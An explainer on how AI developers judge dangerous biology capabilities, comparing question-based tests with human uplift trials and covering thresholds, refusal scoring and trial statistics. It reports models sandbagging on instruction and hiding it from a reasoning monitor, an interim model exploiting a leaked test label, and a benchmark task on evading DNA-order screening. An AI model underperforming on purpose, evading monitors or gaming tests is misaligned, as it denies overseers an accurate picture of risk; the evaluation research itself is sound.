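# When question-based tests and human uplift trials disagree about dangerous AI capabilities

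## The two kinds of test and the decision they serve

Developers test an AI model before release to judge whether it could help someone cause serious harm, but the two main kinds of test, question-based tests and human uplift trials, can lead to opposite conclusions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions. Yet that summer, novices with access to o3 and similar models completed a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

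The score appears in a post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory experiment, which had 153 participants. A developer with both results still has only one decision to make, which is whether the model needs stronger protection.

The harms at issue are large, such as those from biological weapons and cyberattacks. Since 2023, several developers have tied their precautions to what a model can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026) describes the logic as a set of if-then commitments: if a model exceeds a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, then the company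 should adopt stricter safeguards. The tests are used to determine whether a model has crossed that threshold.

### Testing the model and testing people

A proxy test gives questions or computer tasks to the model alone. Evaluators use the result as a stand-in for the harm they worry about, which nobody can safely stage. Suppose a company sells a baking app and wants to know whether it turns beginners into bakers. The company could run a proxy test by asking the app two hundred questions about failed loaves and marking the answers, without anyone baking anything.

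Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. If three in ten beginners bake a decent loaf from cookbooks and videos, and five in ten manage it when they also have the app, the uplift is two in ten. An app that only repeats the cookbook gives no uplift, however well it scores on the questions. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, centres on the same comparison, which it calls "marginal risk", meaning the additional or novel risk that a model introduces.

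An uplift trial measures that gain. Experimenters recruit participants, usually choose at random who gets the AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The control group works without the AI, usually with ordinary internet access. In the baking experiment, these are the beginners with cookbooks and videos but no app. Search engines now show AI answers, so keeping a control group away from AI takes some effort. Hong and colleagues used firewalls on both the devices and the network.

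A developer hopes to use either test to rule a danger out or to rule it in. Ruling it out means showing with enough confidence that a model is below a capability threshold, and ruling it in means showing with enough confidence that the model has crossed it. If a baking app cannot explain what yeast does, it will not make anyone a baker, so a few questions are enough to rule that out. A perfect score on the questions would not be enough to rule it in. That would require people who could not bake a month ago to make many more good loaves with the app than a control group makes without it. The developer decides how much confidence is enough, and a high-stakes threshold calls for more.

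Either test can also produce a false negative, which means it finds no danger where the danger is real, and nothing may show that the test failed. If the oven in the baking trial doesn't get hot enough, both groups will bake badly and the app will look useless, even if its advice is good.

Uplift is the quantity that matters, but developers also use proxy tests, more to save time than to save money. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. The laboratory trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work from a team of four, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. Developers can put an existing set of questions to each new model. Proxy tests don't always save money. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench,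 another set of biology questions.

NIST's advice follows from this difference. Developers should consider starting with automated or otherwise cheap tests, which can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and move to more costly and precise measurements if the results are inconclusive or worrying. This worked well in biology for some years because models did worse than experts on the test questions. METR notes that models now do better than experts on most of them, so the questions can now rarely show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

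### One decision from start to finish

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how the two kinds of test inform a decision. The company published it in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release and describes the model's abilities and safeguards.

Such an assessment begins with a threat model, which states who would cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources. NIST calls this a "threat profile" and lists four things to write down: the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow. One of Anthropic's threat models concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon and use it.

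Any account of the risk has to include the actor, because the same model can help one person a great deal and another very little. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington policy institute CSIS, uses the image of a ladder that leads up to a gate. The rungs are expertise, money, materials and equipment. An actor may already have some of them, AI adds some of the missing ones, and the harm becomes feasible at the gate. A state laboratory starts with most of the rungs, while a novice starts with few and would still lack materials and equipment even with excellent advice.

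The next part is a capability threshold that Anthropic calls CB-1. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" the people in the threat model towards a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The word "significantly" has no number attached, which leaves a good deal to later judgement.

Anthropic then tested Mythos 5.1, which scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 threshold the company had set for notable ability. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts average 0.22. It did much worse on a DNA design test, meeting all the criteria for one of ten targets, when even the lower of the two concern levels required all ten.

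Specialists in biology and chemical defence also worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0, meaning nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, meaning the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. These informed opinions about uplift are useful, but they are weaker evidence than a trial's measurement because there was no control group to check them against.

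Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. The evidence was too indirect to confirm the danger but strong enough that the company could not rule it out, so the company settled the question by policy. It had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having crossed the threshold, and it treated Mythos 5.1 the same way because that model is generally more capable than they are.

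The resulting safeguards include classifiers (small AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers in real time), controls on who can be exempted from the classifiers, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic rated the remaining catastrophic risk as low but not negligible.

Anthropic reached a firmer conclusion about a higher threshold, CB-2. A model crosses it if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Mythos 5.1 had impressive scores on the automated tests. On a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 human participants from the leading edge of the American job market in the field. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that the model lies below CB-2, mainly because people who worked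 with it found few new ideas, over-optimistic plans, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It regards automated tests of models in this class as necessary but not sufficient for the decision. Although the formal finding did not require it, Anthropic restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities more than it had for weaker models.

### What the model can do and what a user can obtain

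A capability threshold concerns the model's underlying ability, which can differ greatly from what a member of the public can get out of the product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Because of the safeguards, a novice with a dangerous question would get much less from Fable than the model could supply.

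Testers therefore have to decide which of the two they are measuring. A model that refuses a question scores the same as one that does not know the answer, so refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. For this reason, Anthropic took several of the Mythos 5.1 scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused. Hong and colleagues likewise gave their participants models without safety classifiers, so classifier refusals cannot explain the trial's result.

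NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. Testing the bare model shows how bad things could get if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. Testing the finished product shows how much risk remains while the safeguards hold. A finding that ordinary users get no dangerous help is useful evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model never needed them.

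### Four combinations of results

With the safeguards set aside, there are four possible combinations of results, since a proxy score can be low or high and a trial may or may not measure an uplift.

| | Uplift measured | No clear uplift measured |
|---|---|---|
| **Low proxy score** | Conflict: the model helps people in a way that the questions missed | Agreement: grounds to rule the danger out |
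| **High proxy score** | Agreement: grounds to rule the danger in, if the trial's task is close enough to the real one | Conflict: the ability did not reach the person, or the trial failed to detect that it did |

The right-hand column needs careful reading because it includes both cases where a trial found no clear gain and cases where nobody ran a trial.

Results are easy to interpret when the two kinds of test agree. Biology before 2025 mostly belongs in the top right, where models trailed experts and gave little cause for concern. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) belongs in the bottom left. It studied biology problems that people solve at a computer and found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Score and uplift were both high, although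 answering correctly on a computer is not the same as getting a result in a lab.

The conflict that has drawn the most attention is a high score with no clear uplift, as in the laboratory trial. A year before that trial appeared, NIST warned in a draft that cheap benchmarks may suggest a danger that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes are not a strong argument that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question but still found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the work ended.

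A low score with real uplift gets less discussion than the opposite conflict and is probably more dangerous. Refusals can cause it, and so can grading errors. Anthropic concedes that the automatic grading in its DNA design test may reject some valid approaches (and pass some designs that would not work). Its narrow tests may also miss the effect of general improvements that make all biological research more productive. An attacker may also put more effort than the evaluators did into getting good work out of the model, a gap that NIST tells developers to allow for. This conflict is hard to catch because of the usual order of testing. If developers run the expensive human trial only after a worrying result on the cheaper question-based test, a reassuring result means that nobody runs the trial that would have exposed the uplift.

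### What each error costs

If a developer misses a real danger, it releases the model with too little protection, and in biology the worst outcome is a catastrophe. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when later evidence comes in. But METR points out that recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build, so the work has to start before the evidence arrives. Once anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), NIST sees very little chance of recalling the model.

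The opposite error is to restrict a model that did not need it, which mostly harms people doing legitimate work. For example, Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. When a classifier flagged a query, a less capable model answered instead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology queries diverted to the weaker model by about 85%, which mainly benefited students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions.

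Anthropic had judged the danger from Fable 5 to be real, but its safeguards were too broad. A developer that wrongly concluded its model had crossed a threshold would block useful work in the same way, with no gain in safety. Much of that work was still blocked after the August update, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. This kept Fable 5 out of professional biology research and drug development.

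## What a low or high score on a question-based test shows

If a low score on a proxy test proved that a model could not help anyone build a weapon, developers could avoid both errors cheaply. The argument for reading a low score that way goes like this:

1. The harm requires a particular ability, such as working out why a virology experiment failed.
2. The test measures that ability.
3. The testers drew out the best performance the model can give.
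4. The model scored low.
5. So the model cannot supply that ability.

The conclusion is true if the premises are, but it covers only one ability. A trained virologist doesn't need a model to troubleshoot experiments, but might still get dangerous help from one with something else. A low score is reassuring only about people who lack the tested ability and cannot get it elsewhere.

Developers usually assume, but have not shown, that causing the harm requires the ability being tested. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesises that a main obstacle for novices is learning to work in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical work with cells, reagents and other biological materials. It chose tests of troubleshooting and of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up in the lab and seldom write down.

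In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute how much tacit knowledge matters. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and they report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a novice might still fail with accurate guidance. But if Brent and McKelvey are right, a model could fail every test of tacit knowledge and still be dangerous.

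### Questions about failed experiments

Whether a test measures the right ability depends on how its makers built it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, and its collaborators made the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which o3 outscored most virologists. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search.

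Each of the remaining 322 questions describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out material it judged too hazardous, so VCT doesn't directly test the most dangerous skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

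Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Random guessing rarely earns credit, succeeding one time in 16 on a four-statement question and one time in 1,024 on a ten-statement question. People who know a lot can also score low. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would earn credit on only about 21% of seven-statement questions, if their mistakes are unrelated.

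SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions from their own specialities, and they averaged a surprisingly low 22.1%. According to Zhang, they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. SecureBio notes that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts were worse than the leading models at finding that consensus. A model that beats 94% of virologists may therefore be giving something like the advice of a good panel of colleagues.

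The o3 result is now out of date, since SecureBio found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. The later scores below come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and from SecureBio's results in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

| | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | 2025 | 22.1% |
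| o3 | early 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

Some developers run only the questions without images, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table. On those questions, the open model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) did roughly as well as the experts, so comparison with the expert baseline can no longer rule out dangerous knowledge in freely downloadable models either.

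LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse, also covers troubleshooting. Each of its ProtocolQA questions presents a published laboratory protocol with a step altered or removed and asks how to correct the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these multiple-choice questions to require short written answers from the model, and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them too.

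GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on this version, about level with the median scientist's 42% and below OpenAI's threshold of 54%. (OpenAI's account of that threshold has shifted. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 54% as the experts' consensus score, while the Astra card gives it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.)

Astra scores more than twice the expert average on one troubleshooting test and matches the median expert on another. The written format doesn't explain the gap, because Astra beat the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which also asks for written answers and draws on unpublished protocols. An evaluator who had run only ProtocolQA might have concluded that Astra lacked the ability. OpenAI ran four such tests, found that Astra beat the threshold on three, and treated the model as able to give novices meaningful help.

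### Computer tasks in place of questions

A model that answers questions well may still be poor at carrying out tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models as agents, which can run code, use software tools and check their own results before submitting them. The three tasks are to design pieces of DNA that fit together into a longer sequence, design DNA orders that get past the safety screening at DNA suppliers, and write code for a liquid-handling robot. A program marks the work against fixed criteria and gives partial credit.

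For comparison, the team recruited biologists who had a PhD or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and averaged 0.33 out of 1 on DNA design, 0.22 on evading the screening and 0.20 on the robot task. Every model that produced a score beat the median expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task. The best score on the screening task, which has no published method to follow, was 0.78.

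The expert scores are probably too low. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a biologist would normally design DNA with a dedicated tool or by hand instead of writing a program, and several of the experts lost marks to coding mistakes. Between 9 and 13 people completed each task, using an earlier version of the instructions than the newer models did. A model that beats their scores has outperformed biologists only at biology tasks done by writing code.

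The team also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote the code, and a human assistant ran it on a robot and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task, possibly because it often failed to check its work in simulation, whereas the laboratory assistant kept returning the code until it ran. For this one routine procedure, the simulated test underestimated what the model could do with a person's help.

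### How a low score can be a false negative

A model can score low because it lacks an ability, but it can also score low because of weak elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to draw out its best performance. Better tools, better instructions, further training and more time can all raise a score. When OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5, for example, it expected GPT-5.5 Pro to do better in some areas because that model runs on roughly ten times the computing budget. For that reason, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what its models can do.

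Refusals cause a different problem, because evaluators have to decide how to count them, and that choice can move a score across the threshold. OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, well below the threshold, when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers, and 90% when it counted them as right answers. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%.

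OpenAI uses the highest figure as a cautious upper bound. This protects against a false negative, but a model can then appear more capable simply because its developer trained it to refuse more often. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's large score increases mostly to that training.

SecureBio and the ABC-Bench team usually exclude refusals from scores, which works well when refusals are rare. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on ABC-Bench's DNA design task, but it refused 58% of the attempts, and the rest may not have been typical. It refused every attempt at the screening task, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so those three models have no score on it. Some responses are also hard to classify as refusals or answers. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often said it was refusing the screening task and then submitted a partly correct answer.

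Testing a version of the model without refusals avoids most of this. The released form of GPT-5.6 Sol refused a newer version of the screening task, but the version without refusals set a new record on it. SecureBio first received an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused 2% of the requests on such a task. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, it received an updated variant that refused all of them. OpenAI had changed the safeguards but not the underlying model.

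A model might also recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. To check whether it could detect sandbagging, OpenAI told two models to do it on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read their written reasoning still caught nearly all of the deliberate mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% of those by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

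The models were following instructions, so this shows only that they can sandbag. The drop was also too small to have misled anyone here. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts the expert score on WMDP at 60%, so even the reduced score would not have looked like missing knowledge. Sandbagging would be more misleading on a test where the model's true score is just above the threshold.

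### How a high score can overstate the danger

A model can also score well without having the ability. The answers may have leaked into its training data, or it may find them online during the test. OpenAI blocks certain websites when it runs the virology questions with web access, and staff review any attempts that an automated check flags as cheating. A leak can be as small as a label in the test software. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick which of five candidates would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a label containing the phrase "single_true", and OpenAI has retired the test.

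A high score may also reflect skill at taking tests, such as spotting patterns in how people write true and false statements. SecureBio's updated test, VCT-v2, makes such shortcuts harder to use. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the update, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. If the models had relied heavily on those shortcuts, their scores should have fallen.

The rule-out argument doesn't work in reverse, even when a high score reflects real ability, because a project that would fail without one necessary ability also needs all the others. OpenAI writes that "severe harm requires a chain of successful steps". Suppose a project has six steps, and a novice with the model succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time but at the sixth only 1% of the time. The whole project would succeed about 0.6% of the time, but a test that covered only the five easier steps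 would make the model look very dangerous.

Agentic tests cover more of the chain of steps than questions do, but not all of it. The three ABC-Bench tasks correspond to steps towards obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence, and its makers note that the tasks do not cover every step. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that seven AI agents could begin to operate specialised biology software, and recommended further testing of whether the agents can design anything with it.

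### After models pass the experts

Once models outscore experts, a test can no longer rule out a danger, and this can happen long before the test is saturated. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2025 that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly and that VCT was an exception. With models scoring about 61%, VCT can still rank new ones. But a rise from 58% to 61% provides little information about risk when experts average 22%.

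Experts also stop being a reliable standard for grading a model once it outscores them. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. When models scored below virologists, the evaluators could reasonably assume the model was wrong. If a model outscores every virologist tested, the key may be wrong instead, and another virologist's opinion isn't enough to settle the question.

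Newer tests increasingly use laboratory results, which can settle such questions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test built on 21 experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The results are unpublished, so the answers cannot have leaked from published papers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers may not show the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

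Harder tests also let developers use the rule-out argument again, but for a higher threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in biology covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without a human. GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four tests OpenAI now uses for this threshold. On one, which involves predicting how mutations change a protein's function, it scored 0.40, below the test's threshold of 0.60. OpenAI also ran a version of the model without refusals, which addresses one of the main causes of false negatives.

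The other premises are weaker. OpenAI admits that worrying scores are difficult to define, and for three of the four tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to define them. The tasks are also only indirectly related to the harm. One, for example, involves viruses that infect only bacteria. The low scores are decent evidence that Astra is not yet an expert designer of proteins and viruses, but 0.60 is mostly a guess at where danger would start.

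### How much weight these tests deserve

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom. They persuaded many people to take the problem seriously, but they rarely convince a sceptic. Above them are proxy tests, then uplift trials in real laboratories, then actual incidents and near-misses. Demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation with a model, have no tier because SecureBio regards them as a way to present evidence.

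The ranking resembles the one in drug development, where a compound goes through test-tube studies before anyone pays for a clinical trial. SecureBio judged that only one laboratory trial so far, run by the group behind the 153-person experiment, was large enough. The top tier is also less conclusive than it sounds, because investigators would have to show that the attack would have failed without AI. The investigations into the 2001 American anthrax letters and the Aum Shinrikyo cult took years even without having to answer that question.

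Critics object that proxy tests miss the real bottlenecks attackers face, so only laboratory trials can show whether AI adds to the risk. SecureBio builds many of these tests and has an interest in defending them, but it concedes much of this criticism, calling the link between test scores and potential harm "poorly understood". It replies that the tests are cheap and repeatable, and that a low score can rule out a danger. The first point still holds, but the second is now much weaker when the danger is AI helping novices.

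Brent and McKelvey draw the opposite lesson from the tests' shortcomings. They worry that inadequate tests make models look too safe, and they want better ones built around the elements that a technical project needs to succeed. Like the critics, they question whether the tests measure what the harm requires, and the answer may depend on the attacker. SecureBio guesses that the first people to cause biological harm with AI will be people who could almost have done it already, rather than complete novices. It expects them to need only a little extra help, perhaps with something that no current test covers.

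## How an uplift trial works and how it can miss a real effect

An uplift trial compares how many people finish a task with the model and how many finish it without. Its designers don't need to know in advance which advice will matter, so the trial can detect help that no test question covers. But they have to choose the people, the task and the time allowed, and poor choices can hide a real effect.

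### From recruitment to result

Designers use a threat model to decide whom to recruit, what task to set, how long to allow and which model to supply. For the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions.

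Designers should also file a plan with a public registry that states what will count as success and how they will analyse the results. Without a fixed plan, they could measure many outcomes and report only the most striking. If the AI had no effect and they tested ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one appeared to show an effect.

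Researchers then assign people to groups at random. People who choose to use AI are often more skilled or motivated than people who don't, so if participants picked their own group, the AI could seem more helpful than it is. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured.

The groups should then work under the same conditions apart from access to the AI. Hong and colleagues put them in separate rooms, gave everyone a study laptop, and blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask a friend. Graders should not know which group produced the work. In the laboratory trial, couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples, and the graders received them in mixed batches.

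Participants in an uplift trial always know whether they have a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two ways this can distort the result. Control participants may get discouraged and make less effort, which exaggerates the uplift, or they may work harder to show they can manage without a chatbot, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

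The main analysis compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including people who dropped out or ignored the AI. Leaving out the dropouts would undo the random assignment. If the people who struggled most without AI dropped out, the rest of the control group would look better than it should.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a comparison in which the AI does the task alone. This shows whether the participants contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answers. The comparison is possible for written plans and computer tasks, but not for laboratory work, which a chatbot cannot do by itself.

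### Measuring the difference

Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, and 15 succeed without AI while 30 succeed with it. The success rates are 20% and 40%. The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other, so here it is 2. (The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness. Here the "risk" is the chance of success.)

Researchers also use the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in the two groups. The odds are 15 to 60 (0.25) without AI and 30 to 45 (0.67) with it, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but here AI doubled the success rate, from 20% to 40%, rather than multiplying it by 2.7. If nobody in the control group succeeds, neither ratio has a finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny.

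A trial with another 150 people would produce somewhat different numbers, and a 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here, the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.2 to 3.4, so the data are consistent with anything from a small gain to more than a tripling.

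### Why rare success weakens a trial

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. It depends partly on the significance level, which is the rate of false alarms the designers will accept. In a one-sided 5% test, the designers report an effect only if the AI group's lead is large enough that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the AI were useless.

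With 75 people per group and the success rates above, the AI group needs about ten more successes than the other group for the difference to be statistically significant. If AI really doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, the expected difference is 15 successes, and the trial has about 85% power to detect the effect.

Suppose instead that the task is harder and AI doubles success from 5% to 10%. On average, about four people would succeed without AI and seven or eight with it, a lead of about four when the test requires about six. Power falls to about 31%, so the trial would miss the doubling more than two times in three. Raising power back to 85% would take about 400 people per group. The laboratory trial had this problem because fewer people finished than its designers had expected.

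Most trials are smaller than this example. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies of how AI affects human performance, six of which were mainly about biology. The median study had 110 participants in total, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

Even a striking result can fall short of statistical significance. If nobody in a control group of 75 completed a dangerous task and four people in an AI group of 75 did, the result would narrowly fail a one-sided 5% test, even though those four successes might be what the developer was worried about.

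The task's difficulty matters as much as the number of people in the trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that few or no controls can complete, because a task that most people can do without AI leaves little room for AI to help. But if the task is so hard that people with AI also fail, the trial cannot detect much either.

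One proposal is to split the work into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Every participant then provides data on every segment. But even if AI helps people with separate segments, that doesn't show that anyone could complete the whole chain.

### Ruling out material uplift

A result that is "not significant" means that the trial failed to show an effect, but there may still be one, and it may even be large. To rule out a danger, a developer must first decide the smallest uplift that would change its decision about safeguards. Uplift of at least that size is material. The developer can rule out material uplift only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that size, and can conclude that uplift is material only if the lower end is above it.

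The table shows four invented trials, with a margin set at a risk ratio of 2.

| Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Significant? | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 1.5 (0.4 to 5.1) | No | Unresolved |
| 100 of 1,000 | 110 of 1,000 | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.4) | No | Ruled out |
| 15 of 75 | 30 of 75 | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) | Yes | Unresolved |
| 400 of 2,000 | 480 of 2,000 | 1.2 (1.1 to 1.3) | Yes | Ruled out |

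Neither of the top two trials found a significant effect, but only the larger one is reassuring, because the smaller one's result is compatible with a fivefold increase. The bottom trial found an effect and showed that it was too small to matter.

The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, or it could pick one just above the upper end of the interval. It also has to decide in advance whether to measure uplift as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. The smallest trial's interval runs from about 5 percentage points below zero to 11 above. With a margin of 15 points, that trial would rule out material uplift, even though it could not exclude a fivefold increase.

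*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon's safety team in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and experts scored them. The team defined material uplift in advance as a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

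This rule sets the evidence needed to conclude that there was uplift. Plans in the other three fields may have failed it because the model helped little or because the scores were too noisy, so the failure alone doesn't show that the uplift was below 10%.

In the revision half of the study, participants wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. Requiring a gain in both halves guards against crediting the model for that improvement, but a model that only helped people improve existing plans would then not count as giving material uplift.

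### How strict the test should be

The 33 guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Their reason is that a false positive in a young field sets a bad precedent for later studies. They allow a looser level for direct replications and very large trials.

Vaccaro and colleagues give priority to avoiding missed effects, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. They would keep the significance level at 0.05 and make the trial large enough to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety. They would also correct less strictly for testing many outcomes, since these corrections can hide real risks.

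The choice makes a large difference to a trial with 75 people per group and a one-sided test.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 85% | 54% |
| 5% | 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 5% | 25% | 97% | 81% |

At the stricter level, a trial that would otherwise usually detect a doubling from 20% to 40% detects it only slightly more than half the time. The bottom row shows a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect of concern. If smaller effects can be ignored, 75 people per group are enough even when success is rare. But Vaccaro and colleagues don't explain why a smaller increase would be tolerable, and if the harm is a catastrophe, a doubling may well matter.

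Much of this disagreement goes away if nobody treats "not significant" as "safe". A developer can require strong evidence before announcing that a model gives uplift, and also require an interval below the margin before announcing that it does not. Both sides support the second requirement to some extent. Vaccaro and colleagues call for equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within preset limits, and the guidelines suggest them for small or null effects. Many trials will still be too small to support either announcement.

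### Errors that more participants would not fix

A larger trial narrows the confidence interval, but the interval may still be centred on the wrong value. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed described many ways this can happen, most of which make uplift look smaller than it is. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, mainly with researchers at American universities and independent institutes, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

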